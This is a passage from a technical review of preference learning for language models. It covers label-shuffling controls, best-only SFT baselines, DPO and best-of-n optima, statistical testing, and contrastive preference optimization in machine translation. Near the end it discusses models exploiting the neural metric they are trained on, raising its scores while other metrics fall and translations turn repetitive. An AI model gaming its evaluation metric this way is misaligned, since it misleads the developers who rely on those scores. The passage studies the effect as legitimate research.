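$$\ell(m) = -(1-p)\log\sigma(m) - p\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \ell'(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-p).$$

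At the start of training $m=0$, so the slope is $p - 0.5$. With correct labels the slope is −0.5, which moves the model towards the better output. With 40% of the labels flipped, it is −0.1, a fifth as large. Randomly shuffling each pair flips half the labels on average, which makes the slope zero. The loss is then lowest at $m=0$, where the two outputs have the same relative probability as in the frozen starting model.

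A partial shuffle therefore still contains a preference signal. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a DPO model ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly after training on labels with no flips, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped at random and 57.0% with 40%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Flips that depended on output length reduced accuracy more, to 51.7% at a flip rate of only 10%. A shuffled arm should therefore flip labels without regard to length. If annotators tend to choose longer outputs, even a proper shuffle also removes that pattern, so a win for the true labels could mean only that the model has learned to write more.

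Shuffled-label DPO is also a poor control for the effect of training on new text. On average it pushes the model towards neither output, so the model has little opportunity to learn a new term from a professional translation, whereas it could learn the term through SFT. If DPO with true labels beats DPO with shuffled labels, the labels contain something useful, but SFT on the best outputs might have produced the same gain.

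The effect of tied labels depends on the loss. In DPO, treating a tie as an even chance of either label gives the same expected loss as a complete shuffle. In the score-weighted translation loss, equal scores make every $d$ zero, which leaves only the SFT term. In SFT with preference-based weights, ties reduce the method to SFT on all outputs.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this last kind of tie as their control in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They trained two language models on two datasets of human-written answers, weighting the answers according to readers' votes, and compared the results with those from equal weights on the same answers. They also shuffled the vote-based weights among the answers to each prompt, ten times for each of the four combinations of model and dataset. The true weights and all forty shuffled versions made unseen human answers less probable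 than equal weighting did, but the true weights improved the model's separation of preferred from rejected answers more than any shuffled version did.

This design separates the effect of the preferences from the effect of unequal weights. For five answers with evenly spaced scores, the strongest setting that favours preferred answers gives weights of about 0.52, 0.26, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03. One over the sum of their squares is 2.8, so the training is in one sense closer to using three answers than five, whichever answers get the large weights. Ten random shuffles also make a much stronger test than one. If the true weights were no different from random ones, they would beat a single shuffle half the time, but all ten only one time in eleven.

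Information about the true labels can leak into a shuffled arm. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained models' internal representations to match human moral judgements, and included a control with shuffled judgements. The real method reduced successful attacks by 11.45 points for one model and 2.00 points for another, while the control reduced them by 2.34 and 1.33 points. Li and colleagues point out that the control still had some signal, because they chose its saved version by how well it matched the true judgements on validation data.

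Training on reversed labels tests whether the direction of the preferences matters. If it also raises the score, the gain cannot depend on favouring the better output. If the score falls, the labels contain information that affects the model, but the gap between training on true and reversed labels overstates the benefit of the true ones. For example, if true labels add 2 points and reversed labels remove 2, the gap is 4 points, twice the actual benefit.

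### Four counts and four baselines

Suppose a preference arm has 1,000 prompts, each with five different 100-token outputs. The arm makes one pass over this data with a loss over ranked lists, processing 25 prompts per update. The SFT arms process 50 outputs per update.

| Arm | Count to match | Prompts | Different outputs | Output tokens | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 40 |
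| Best output, one pass | Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| All five outputs, one pass | Outputs | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 100 |
| Best output, five passes | Tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 100 |
| Best output, two passes | Updates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40 |

Training on all five outputs also matches the token count, but four-fifths of those tokens come from inferior outputs. To get the same number of tokens from the best outputs alone, a researcher has to repeat them.

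Training five times on the best output takes the same number of tokens and updates as training once on five different outputs, but it trains the model towards a different result. With a single output, the SFT loss is lowest, at zero, when the model gives that output a probability of 1. With five outputs, the average loss is lowest, at $\log 5$ (about 1.61), when each has a probability of 0.2. Repeating one output can lead the model to memorise its wording, while training on five outputs shows it several ways to answer, including some bad ones.

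If SFT on all five outputs processed 125 outputs per update, it would have the same number of prompts, outputs, tokens and updates as preference learning. However, it would still imitate worse text on average than best-only training does. Matching the counts therefore does not make it a fair control, because it would imitate outputs that preference learning learns to avoid.

The counts also depend on the preference loss. If researchers split each ranking into ten pairs for DPO, every output appears in four pairs, so one pass processes 2 million output tokens without any new text. "The same amount of data" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states the unit. A sensible compromise is to use the same prompts in every arm and choose the number of passes for each arm based on validation scores. Researchers can then add a separate arm with all the outputs to measure the effect of the additional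 text.

### Why the differences are not shares

It is tempting to arrange the arms in order and treat each increase as the contribution of one ingredient. This works only if the ingredients do not affect each other. Suppose new prompts and preference judgements can each be present or absent, with these hypothetical scores:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best output | 60 | 64 |
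| Preference learning | 64 | 65 |

If we start from 60 and add the new prompts first, they contribute 4 points and the preferences 1, whereas adding the preferences first reverses these figures. The share of the gain credited to the new prompts is therefore 80% or 20%, depending on the order. The interaction is $65 - 64 - 64 + 60 = -3$, so the two ingredients together gain 3 points less than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because both correct some of the same mistakes.

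In Zhao and colleagues' summarisation experiments, SFT on the best of eight summaries raised the win rate by 20.5 points on its own. When they used those best summaries instead of the reference summaries for the SFT term in their preference loss, the win rate changed by −0.7 points with one ranking method and +1.1 with another. They conclude that the gain from SFT on the best summaries "is not additive". The preference loss already trained on pairs drawn from the model's own summaries, so using the best ones in the SFT term added little.

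Interactions can also work the other way. In the translation ablation, the SFT term mattered only once the score distances were removed. REF alone reproduced 47% of the gain in that study, but because of such interactions, extra data did not necessarily cause 47% of the gain in the preference arm.

The residual gain avoids this problem because it measures only how much a developer who already has the best baseline would gain by switching to preference learning. To measure an interaction, researchers need all four cells of the table, including preference learning on the old prompts, which requires ranking outputs for prompts that the first SFT stage already used.

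### Cloning only the best episodes

A similar question arose in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed record of past episodes, each with a total reward called its return. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a model that trains on all the episodes, good and bad, with their returns as part of the input. At test time, the user specifies a high return. The paper also examines whether this amounts to imitating the good episodes.

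The control was percentile behaviour cloning, which imitates only the top X% of the data by return. Across eight robot-control datasets, imitating all the data scored 39.5 points on average, and imitating the top 10% scored 56.7. The Decision Transformer, which used all the data, has eight scores that average 54.9, although the paper's table gives 56.1. By either figure, imitating the best data did at least as well as the Decision Transformer.

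On four Atari games with much less data, imitating only the top 10% of episodes worked poorly. It scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 138.9 for imitating everything and 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. Keeping only the best episodes can discard most of the situations a system could learn from. A best-only baseline in preference learning avoids the worst of this problem because it keeps every prompt, but only if each prompt has at least one good output.

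*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested this again with five random seeds per result. On nine robot-control datasets where the reward came only at the end of an episode, a small, simple network that imitated the top 10% of episodes averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. Because these methods used different networks as well as different data, the paper also reports a Decision Transformer trained on only the top 10%. It averaged 72.9, so with the network held constant, the worse episodes seemed to help slightly. On two other tasks the filtered version did better, with a success rate of 0.91 against 0.86. The simple baseline is the right comparison for choosing a method, but testing whether bad episodes contain useful information requires keeping the network the same.

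### Tuning, seeds and paired tests

Each arm needs its own learning rate and number of passes, and should get a similar number of tuning attempts. For example, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) included a control arm that combined DPO with an SFT term on the chosen output. It tried five weights for the SFT term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best result. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) also added an SFT term to its DPO control, so that the control could use the same extra unpaired data as the new method, and set the weight to 1. The two losses use different data, so 0.03 may not suit both, but a control tried with only one weight may be weaker than it could be.

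Unequal tuning can make one arm look better than an equally good one if researchers select settings by their test scores. Suppose an arm's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best score among nine equally good settings will be about 0.6 points too high on average, while the score of a baseline with one setting will not be inflated in this way. Selecting settings on separate validation data keeps this bias out of the test scores. Methods also differ in how much tuning they need in practice. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the return a user requests from a Decision Transformer can add considerably to the tuning if nobody knows a suitable value.

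Repeating a training run with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active with random data selection for DPO, reports means and variances over several seeds. Yuan and colleagues instead repeated each comparison in four combinations of model and dataset. This gives some evidence that a result is general, but if each direction were equally likely, all four results would still point the same way one time in eight.

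A paired test makes better use of the test prompts. Since every arm answers the same prompts, researchers can subtract the two scores for each prompt and average the differences, which removes most of the variation between easy and hard prompts. For two arms with the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their scores on $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

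With $s=10$, $n=500$ and $\rho=0.8$, the standard error is 0.28 points. Ignoring the pairing would raise it to 0.63, too large for a 1-point difference to be statistically significant. The formula covers only variation from the choice of test prompts. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points and each arm has three runs, training adds a standard error of about 0.33, which brings the total to about 0.43.

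When several people judge the same prompt, their judgements are not independent. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem with several answers per prompt and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) illustrates how to read a null result. Its SFT model beat the starting model in 51.3% of judgements and lost in 14.4%. After additional DPO training, the model beat the starting model in 45.8% and lost in 12.7%. In a direct comparison, the DPO model was slightly ahead of the SFT model, by a margin too small to be conclusive, so the lower win rate against the starting model does not establish that DPO did harm. The 448 judgements comparing the DPO model with the starting model covered only 148 prompts.

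Such a result does not show that the preference pairs contributed nothing. If the 95% confidence interval for a residual gain runs from −0.5 to 1.1 points, the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain of 1 point. To conclude that preferences add nothing of practical importance, researchers should decide beforehand the smallest gain that would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it.

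## How much could training on the best outputs achieve in principle?

A residual gain is easier to interpret if we know where each method would end up with unlimited data. A model flexible enough to represent any distribution over outputs would end up at the optimum of the loss, which we can calculate exactly in simple cases. Best-only SFT and DPO have different optima even when they train on the same pairs, so DPO can do better for reasons unrelated to what the rejected outputs contain.

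### A model that is right 30% of the time

Suppose a model gives a good answer to a prompt 30% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time. For each training pair, it writes two answers independently and an annotator chooses one. If one answer is good and the other is bad, the annotator chooses the good one 90% of the time. Otherwise, the annotator chooses at random.

Both answers are good in 9% of pairs, and exactly one is good in 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The share of good answers among the chosen ones is therefore

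$$0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.9 = 0.468.$$

SFT on the chosen answers converges to the same share. If the model gives good answers with probability $q$, the average loss is $-0.468\log q - 0.532\log(1-q)$ plus a constant, which is lowest at $q = 0.468$. More pairs would make the estimate of this share more precise but would not raise the share itself. Perfect annotators would raise the share only to 51%, because both answers are bad in the other 49% of pairs.

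DPO does not imitate the mixture of chosen answers. It fits the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair. Let $m$ be the reward of a good answer minus that of a bad one. With 10% of the labels wrong, the slope of the expected loss is $\sigma(m) - 0.9$, by the formula for flipped labels in the previous section. The slope is zero when $m = \log 9$, about 2.2. Each reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio to the frozen starting model, so at the optimum

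$$\beta\left[\log\frac{q}{0.3} - \log\frac{1-q}{0.7}\right] = \log 9, \qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 9^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a good answer are 27 to 7, a probability of 79.4%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor of 9 becomes 81 and the share of good answers rises to 97.2%. More generally, when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

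Best-only training can also go further if developers repeat it. After the first round, the new model writes fresh pairs, annotators judge them, and SFT runs again on the chosen answers. If the current share of good answers is $p$, the next one is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.9 = p + 0.8\,p(1-p).$$

Starting from 46.8%, this gives 66.7% and then 84.5%, and further rounds approach 100%. So 46.8% is a limit on one round of best-only training, not on imitation in general. However, each round needs new judgements. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

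The table also gives each model's win rate, the probability that annotators prefer its answer to one from the starting model. A good answer wins 78% of these comparisons on average and a bad one 38%, so even a model that gave only good answers would have a win rate of 78%.

| Training | Good answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Best-only, one round | 46.8% | 56.7% |
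| Best-only, two rounds | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Best-only, three rounds | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| DPO optimum, β = 4 | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 79.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 97.2% | 76.9% |

The DPO rows and the one-round row use the same pairs, but the residual gain in good answers is about 50 points with $\beta = 0.5$, 33 with $\beta = 1$ and −4 with $\beta = 4$. It would be zero at a $\beta$ of about 3.06. The rejected answers are identical in all these cases, so the size of the residual gain cannot measure how much information they contain.

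Weak preferences make the contrast larger. If annotators preferred good answers only 60% of the time, one round of best-only training would converge to 34.2%. DPO's optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would be 96.1%, because a small $\beta$ amplifies even a slight preference.

### The best of n samples

Best-only training has its own setting for how far it goes, which is the number of samples $n$ from which the best one comes. Suppose that the scores contain no errors and no ties. Let $u(x,y)$ be the fraction of the starting model's outputs that $y$ beats. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ outputs it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The best-of-n distribution is therefore

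$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = n\,u(x,y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With unlimited data, SFT on the best of $n$ samples converges to this distribution. Since $u$ is at most 1, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. An excellent answer that the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear at most 8 times in 10,000 after one round of SFT on the best of eight. DPO has no such cap on how much it can raise a probability.

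The win rate of the best of $n$ outputs against the starting model is $n/(n+1)$. If we draw $n+1$ outputs from the starting model and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability $1/(n+1)$. Two samples give a win rate of 66.7%, eight give 88.9% and 64 give 98.5%.

A second formula measures how far the distribution has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over outputs from the new distribution, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Here the log-ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, so

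$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.19 for two samples, 1.20 for eight and 3.17 for 64.

Researchers used the divergence formula before they had settled when it holds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to calculate the divergence of systems that pick the best of several summaries, and later papers often cite a 2022 derivation by Hilton and Gao. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proved that the win rate is exactly $n/(n+1)$ when scores are continuous. Without that assumption, $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound.

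Ties make the two formulas too high. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large $n$ becomes, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the opponent also gives the good output half the time. Exact duplicates matter little for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word. But for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where one answer has a high probability, Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Coarse scores also cause ties between different texts.

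Gui and colleagues also compared best-of-n with the highest win rate any method could achieve at the same divergence from the reference model. The distribution that achieves this win rate is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{c\,u(x,y)}$, where the constant $c$ sets the divergence. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower, and the gap is largest at $n=2$.

If scores have no ties or errors, therefore, no preference-learning method can have an optimum that beats best-only by more than one percentage point in win rate at the same divergence from the starting model. A larger advantage at the optimum requires moving further from that model. Best-only can also move further, either by using a larger $n$ or by repeating the process. The best of two samples from the best-of-two distribution is the best of four original samples, so a second round raises the win rate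 from 66.7% to 80%, and a third raises it to 88.9%.

### When DPO and best-only have the same optimum

Best-of-n describes one way of producing chosen outputs. Pan and colleagues derived DPO's optimum for chosen and rejected outputs from any source, provided the two are independent of each other. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen outputs for a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. The optimum is then

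$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ratio comes from how often each of two outputs, $a$ and $b$, is chosen over the other. If chosen and rejected outputs are independent, pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward of $a$ minus the reward of $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the first frequency to the second. This is true for every pair if the reward of each output is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant. The result holds even if annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

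If the rejected outputs come from the frozen starting model and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$. DPO and best-only then have the same optimum, so the residual gain with unlimited data is zero.

This equality fails if only $\beta$ changes. Suppose a researcher keeps the chosen answers from the worked example, 46.8% of them good, but replaces every rejected answer with a random sample from the frozen starting model. No annotator has judged these replacements. The optimum then has 38.0% good answers at $\beta = 2$, 46.8% at $\beta = 1$, 64.4% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$.

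The chosen answers already show the direction of the preference. Good answers are 1.56 times as common among them as in the starting model, and bad ones are 0.76 times as common. SFT on the chosen answers applies these factors once, while DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ applies them twice. The residual gain of 17.6 points at $\beta = 0.5$ comes from how strongly the objective applies the preference, not from extra information in the rejected outputs, since random samples add none.

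To test whether the rejected outputs add information, researchers need to separate that effect from the effect of divergence from the reference model. They can train DPO with several values of $\beta$ and best-only with several values of $n$, then compare the scores at equal divergence. Replacing the rejected outputs with random samples is another useful control. If DPO with the real rejected outputs does better at every level of divergence, those outputs probably contain information that the chosen ones lack.

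### What independence leaves out

Ordinary preference pairs do not meet the independence assumption. In the worked example, the rejected answer is good when both answers are good or when the annotator wrongly rejects the only good one, which makes 9% + 4.2% = 13.2% of pairs. Putting the chosen and rejected shares into the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives

$$\frac{0.3\times\frac{0.468}{0.132}}{0.3\times\frac{0.468}{0.132} + 0.7\times\frac{0.532}{0.868}} = 0.713.$$

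The actual optimum for these pairs is 79.4%. The formula gives the lower figure because it assumes that chosen and rejected answers are independent, which changes how often good answers are paired with bad ones. In the real pairs, a good answer beats a bad one nine times for every loss. Shuffling the rejected answers among the pairs would lower that ratio to about 5.8 to 1. The theorem fits data in which chosen and rejected outputs come from separate sources, such as human-written answers paired with samples from a model. It is only an approximation when both come from one annotated comparison.

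Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen outputs limits what DPO can achieve, and they consider it unreasonable to expect a model much better than its chosen samples. However, DPO can exceed the average quality of the chosen outputs by concentrating on the better ones. In the worked example, only 46.8% of the chosen answers are good, but the share of good answers at DPO's optimum is well above that with either form of rejected answer if $\beta$ is small enough. The formula gives no reason to expect DPO to write a kind of answer that never appears among the chosen outputs.

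That second limit corresponds to another of their theorems, under which one training step does not change the probability of an output absent from the preference data. The proof applies to models where each output's probability can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, so the theorem is better evidence about where the loss provides a signal than about what a trained model will do.

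### Fresh rejected outputs

A third theorem concerns a different training procedure. The chosen outputs stay fixed, but the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model as it trains. Pan and colleagues show that the DPO gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

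where the SFT loss uses only the chosen outputs.

The proof begins with the weight that DPO puts on each pair, $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which is close to one half when the differences in reward are small. With equal weights, the pushes away from the rejected outputs cancel on average, because a model's probabilities always sum to one and so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its own samples is exactly zero. This leaves half an SFT step on the chosen outputs, multiplied by $\beta$, and a smaller pull towards the frozen starting model.

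The argument requires that the chosen and rejected outputs be independent and that $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios be small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios that differ by 30, the true weight is about 0.05, but the straight-line approximation in the proof gives −0.25. The approximation is therefore most reliable early in training, when the difference is still small.

In the worked example, we can solve for the balance point without the approximation. With fixed chosen answers, freshly sampled rejected ones and $\beta = 0.1$, training settles at 45.2% good answers, slightly below best-only. If the rejected answers instead come from the frozen starting model, the figure is 99.8%. Freshly sampled rejected answers improve along with the model, so their contrast with the chosen answers disappears as the model approaches them. Rejected answers from the frozen model leave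 a contrast that DPO can keep exploiting. A later section discusses Pan and colleagues' test of the predicted similarity to SFT in general assistants.

### Measuring the limit as a win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) approach the same limit by defining what counts as success. They require an evaluation to score an output higher when annotators are more likely to prefer it, and to weight each output by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rates meet both requirements, where "win rates" includes versions that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

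They then examine whether a training objective has two properties: any improvement in the objective improves the win rate, and the objective's optimum has the highest possible win rate. SFT on the chosen outputs has neither property. DPO lacks the first and has only a modified form of the second, since its optimum is the best among models within a certain distance of the starting model.

Suppose both outputs in each pair are sampled from the starting model, and let $a(x,y)$ be the average probability that annotators prefer $y$ to another output from that model. SFT on the chosen outputs then converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$. In the worked example, $a$ is 0.78 for good answers and 0.38 for bad ones. Multiplying these by the starting model's probabilities of good and bad answers, 0.3 and 0.7, gives 0.234 and 0.266, so good answers make up 46.8%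 of the trained model's outputs, as before.

The win rate of this distribution against the starting model is exactly

$$\frac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_y\,a(x,y)\big].$$

The variance is taken over the starting model's outputs for one prompt. For the worked example it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.0336, which gives the 56.7% in the table. Without ties or errors, $a$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the formula gives the win rate of two-thirds for the best of two.

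The gain from one round of best-only training therefore depends on how much the starting model's outputs differ in quality. If annotators like them all equally, there is no best output to select. A best-only baseline may do poorly in an experiment just because the model's samples were too similar, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend more varied samples to improve it.

They also extend the theorem to other rules for selecting outputs. Let $f(x,y)$ be the average probability that the rule keeps $y$. The win rate is then one half plus the average of $\operatorname{Cov}(f,a)/\mathbb{E}[f]$ over prompts. A rule works well if it keeps few outputs and they are much better than the rest.

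The strength of a best-only baseline depends a great deal on how strictly it selects. Suppose three independent annotators judge each pair in the worked example, and the researcher keeps the chosen answer only if they all agree. A good answer is kept in 72.9% of comparisons with a bad one, and a bad answer is kept in 0.1% of comparisons with a good one. The rule keeps an answer from about 45% of pairs, and 72.8% of those answers are good. A single round of SFT could therefore reach 72.8% instead of 46.8%. This rule would need three times as many judgements, but the loss would not use any rejected outputs.

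### Why trained models miss the optimum

With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, the DPO optimum for the original pairs in the worked example produces fewer than one bad answer in a billion. No practical training run would reach that optimum. It shows the direction in which a method changes the model and how large the change could be, but it does not predict a score.

One obstacle is that real datasets rarely contain the same pair of texts twice. In the worked example, DPO's optimum is finite because annotators sometimes prefer the bad answer. If a pair appears only once, its single label looks certain, and the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows.

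Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that, for a single pair, DPO can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by driving the rejected output's probability to zero, even if the chosen output also becomes less probable. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier, and the lost probability goes to other outputs. For example, if the chosen output's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected output's from 0.1 to 0.0001, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.43, but almost 80% of the probability is now on outputs that may be worse than either. SFT on the chosen output could not lower its loss this way.

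Even with unlimited data, a model with a lower DPO loss can be worse. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, a model has three possible answers, ordered from best to worst, with starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Training could change these to 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, or to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has a lower loss (0.59 against 0.64), but it also has a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70) and is slightly further from the starting model. A DPO run that stops before its optimum may therefore have improved the model less than its loss suggests.

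Zhang and Ranganath compared predicted and actual win rates for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a second model as the judge. The methods that could improve the most in theory were the hardest to optimise. SFT on the chosen outputs and DPO with larger values of $\beta$ performed about as the theory predicts, while DPO with smaller values and reinforcement learning with a reward model fell short. On one dataset, reinforcement learning reached a win rate of 58.5% with $\beta = 1$ and 66.7% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 62.1% with $\beta = 0.001$, even though a smaller $\beta$ gives a better optimum.

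SFT can miss its optimum too. Gui and colleagues trained the same small model on the best of eight samples, which in theory gives a win rate of 88.9%, but it improved only marginally over the starting model. They also designed a pairwise loss that compares the best and worst of the eight samples, with a constant intended to make the best-of-$n$ distribution its optimum. Its actual optimum is slightly different, since for $n = 2$ a direct calculation gives a win rate of 65.7%, against 66.7% for best-of-two. In the experiments, the model learned much more from the same number of prompts with the pairwise loss, although its responses also tended to become very long.

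A residual gain can therefore come from faster learning or a more distant optimum, or both. Adding prompts can help distinguish the two. If best-only training is only slower, its score should catch up as its dataset grows. If it has already converged, as at 46.8% in the worked example, more pairs of the same kind will not help, and the researcher has to select more strictly or draw new samples from the improved model.

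## Does the gain in translation survive training on the preferred outputs?

Several translation studies use contrastive preference optimization (CPO), whose loss is SFT on the chosen translation plus one pairwise term. SFT on the same translations is the best-only baseline, and it differs from CPO only by that term. CPO usually scores higher than this baseline on neural metrics. Its lead can disappear or reverse when the metric measures text overlap, or when a single writer supplies all the chosen translations.

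### The extra term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, proposed the loss in January 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big].$$

The pairwise term is the DPO loss without the frozen starting model, which saves memory and computing time. To derive it, Xu and colleagues replaced the frozen model with an ideal one that gives every chosen translation a probability of 1. They proved that the pairwise term is then an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps the trained model close to the chosen translations. For two translations, the MAPLE loss has the same form, with the score difference in place of $\beta$.

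A training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen translation up with strength $1+\beta w$ and that of the rejected one down with strength $\beta w$, where

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two equally probable translations, these strengths are 1.05 and 0.05, so the formula as printed is close to plain SFT. But training code often averages the SFT term over tokens. For a 40-token translation, this reduces the SFT push from 1 to 0.025, which is smaller than the pairwise push of 0.05.

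Leaving out the frozen model also changes which pairs have the most influence. In DPO, $w$ starts at 0.5 for every pair, whereas in CPO it starts at 0.95 if the chosen translation has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −10. The pairwise term therefore affects training most when the chosen translation is unlike what the model itself would write.

### The original comparison

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B, a translation model built on Llama 2. They took about 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200 for each pairing of English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, and used them in both directions. Each sentence had three candidate translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B. Two neural metrics, xCOMET-QE and CometKiwi, scored the candidates against the source text without using a reference. The candidate with the highest average score became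 the chosen output, and the one with the lowest became the rejected output. The reference was the chosen output for 17% to 27% of sentences, depending on the language.

The table gives average scores on the WMT test sets of 2021 (Icelandic) and 2022 (the other languages).

| Training | xCOMET-QE, into English | CometKiwi, into English | BLEU, into English | xCOMET-QE, out of English | CometKiwi, out of English | BLEU, out of English |
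|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.74 | 81.50 | 35.82 | 92.76 | 82.66 | 31.87 |
| SFT on chosen | 88.40 | 81.99 | 36.53 | 92.54 | 82.42 | 30.90 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 81.36 | 35.28 | 92.25 | 82.07 | 30.87 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 82.43 | 35.45 | 94.05 | 85.74 | 27.03 |

For translation into English, SFT on the chosen translations produces 70% of CPO's gain on xCOMET-QE, and CPO scores 0.71 points higher than SFT. For translation out of English, SFT scores slightly below the starting model, and CPO scores higher than SFT by 1.51 points on xCOMET-QE and 3.32 on CometKiwi. ALMA-13B had already trained on part of FLORES-200, so it may have learned little from the references among the chosen translations.

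In translation out of English, CPO scores 3.32 points above SFT on CometKiwi but 3.87 points below it on BLEU. By the calibration of Kocmi and colleagues, humans would agree with a CometKiwi difference of that size almost 95% of the time and with a BLEU difference of that size more than 85% of the time, yet the two rankings can't both be right. The calibration comes from ordinary translation systems, and it may not hold for a model trained on preferences that CometKiwi itself produced.

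Xu and colleagues considered whether CPO had learned to raise its metric scores without translating better. They argued that if this were easy, SFT and DPO on the same data would also have raised the scores, but neither did when translating out of English. The argument is weak, because a loss that follows the metric's preferences more strongly can also exploit its errors more.

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ranked a model's own translations with the neural metric BLEURT and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, BLEURT rose from 60.3 to 64.5, but COMET fell from 77.0 to 71.3 and BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9, and the model's translations tended to be repetitive. With $\beta = 0.7$, BLEURT still rose to 63.3, COMET rose to 77.7 and BLEU did not change.

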